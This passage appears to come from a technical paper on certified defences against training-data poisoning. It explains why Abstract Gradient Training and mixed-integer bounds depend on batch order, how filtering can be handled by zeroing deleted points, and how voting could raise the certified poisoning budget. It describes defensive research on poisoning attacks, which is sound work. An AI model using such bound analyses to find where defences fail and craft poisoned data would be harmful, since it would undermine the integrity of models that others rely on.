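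Abstract Gradient Training and the mixed-integer programs also depend on the order of the data, because both assume that a poisoned point takes the same place in the same batch as the clean point it replaces. If the filter deletes a point and the rest move up, the contents of every later batch change. The defender can prevent this by leaving the deleted point's place empty and counting its gradient as zero. Deleting a point is then one of the replacements that the clipped version already covers, so a fixed filter does not increase the budget. The version for limited changes no longer applies, because a small change to an input can now remove its whole gradient.

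Sosnin and colleagues suggested in 2025 combining their interval method with voting. If the method could prove that every network's answer survives any four changes to its own part of the training data, an attacker would need at least five points to change one vote, and the budget of 224 would grow to 1,124. This would be difficult because the parts are small and the method gives its best bounds with large batches.
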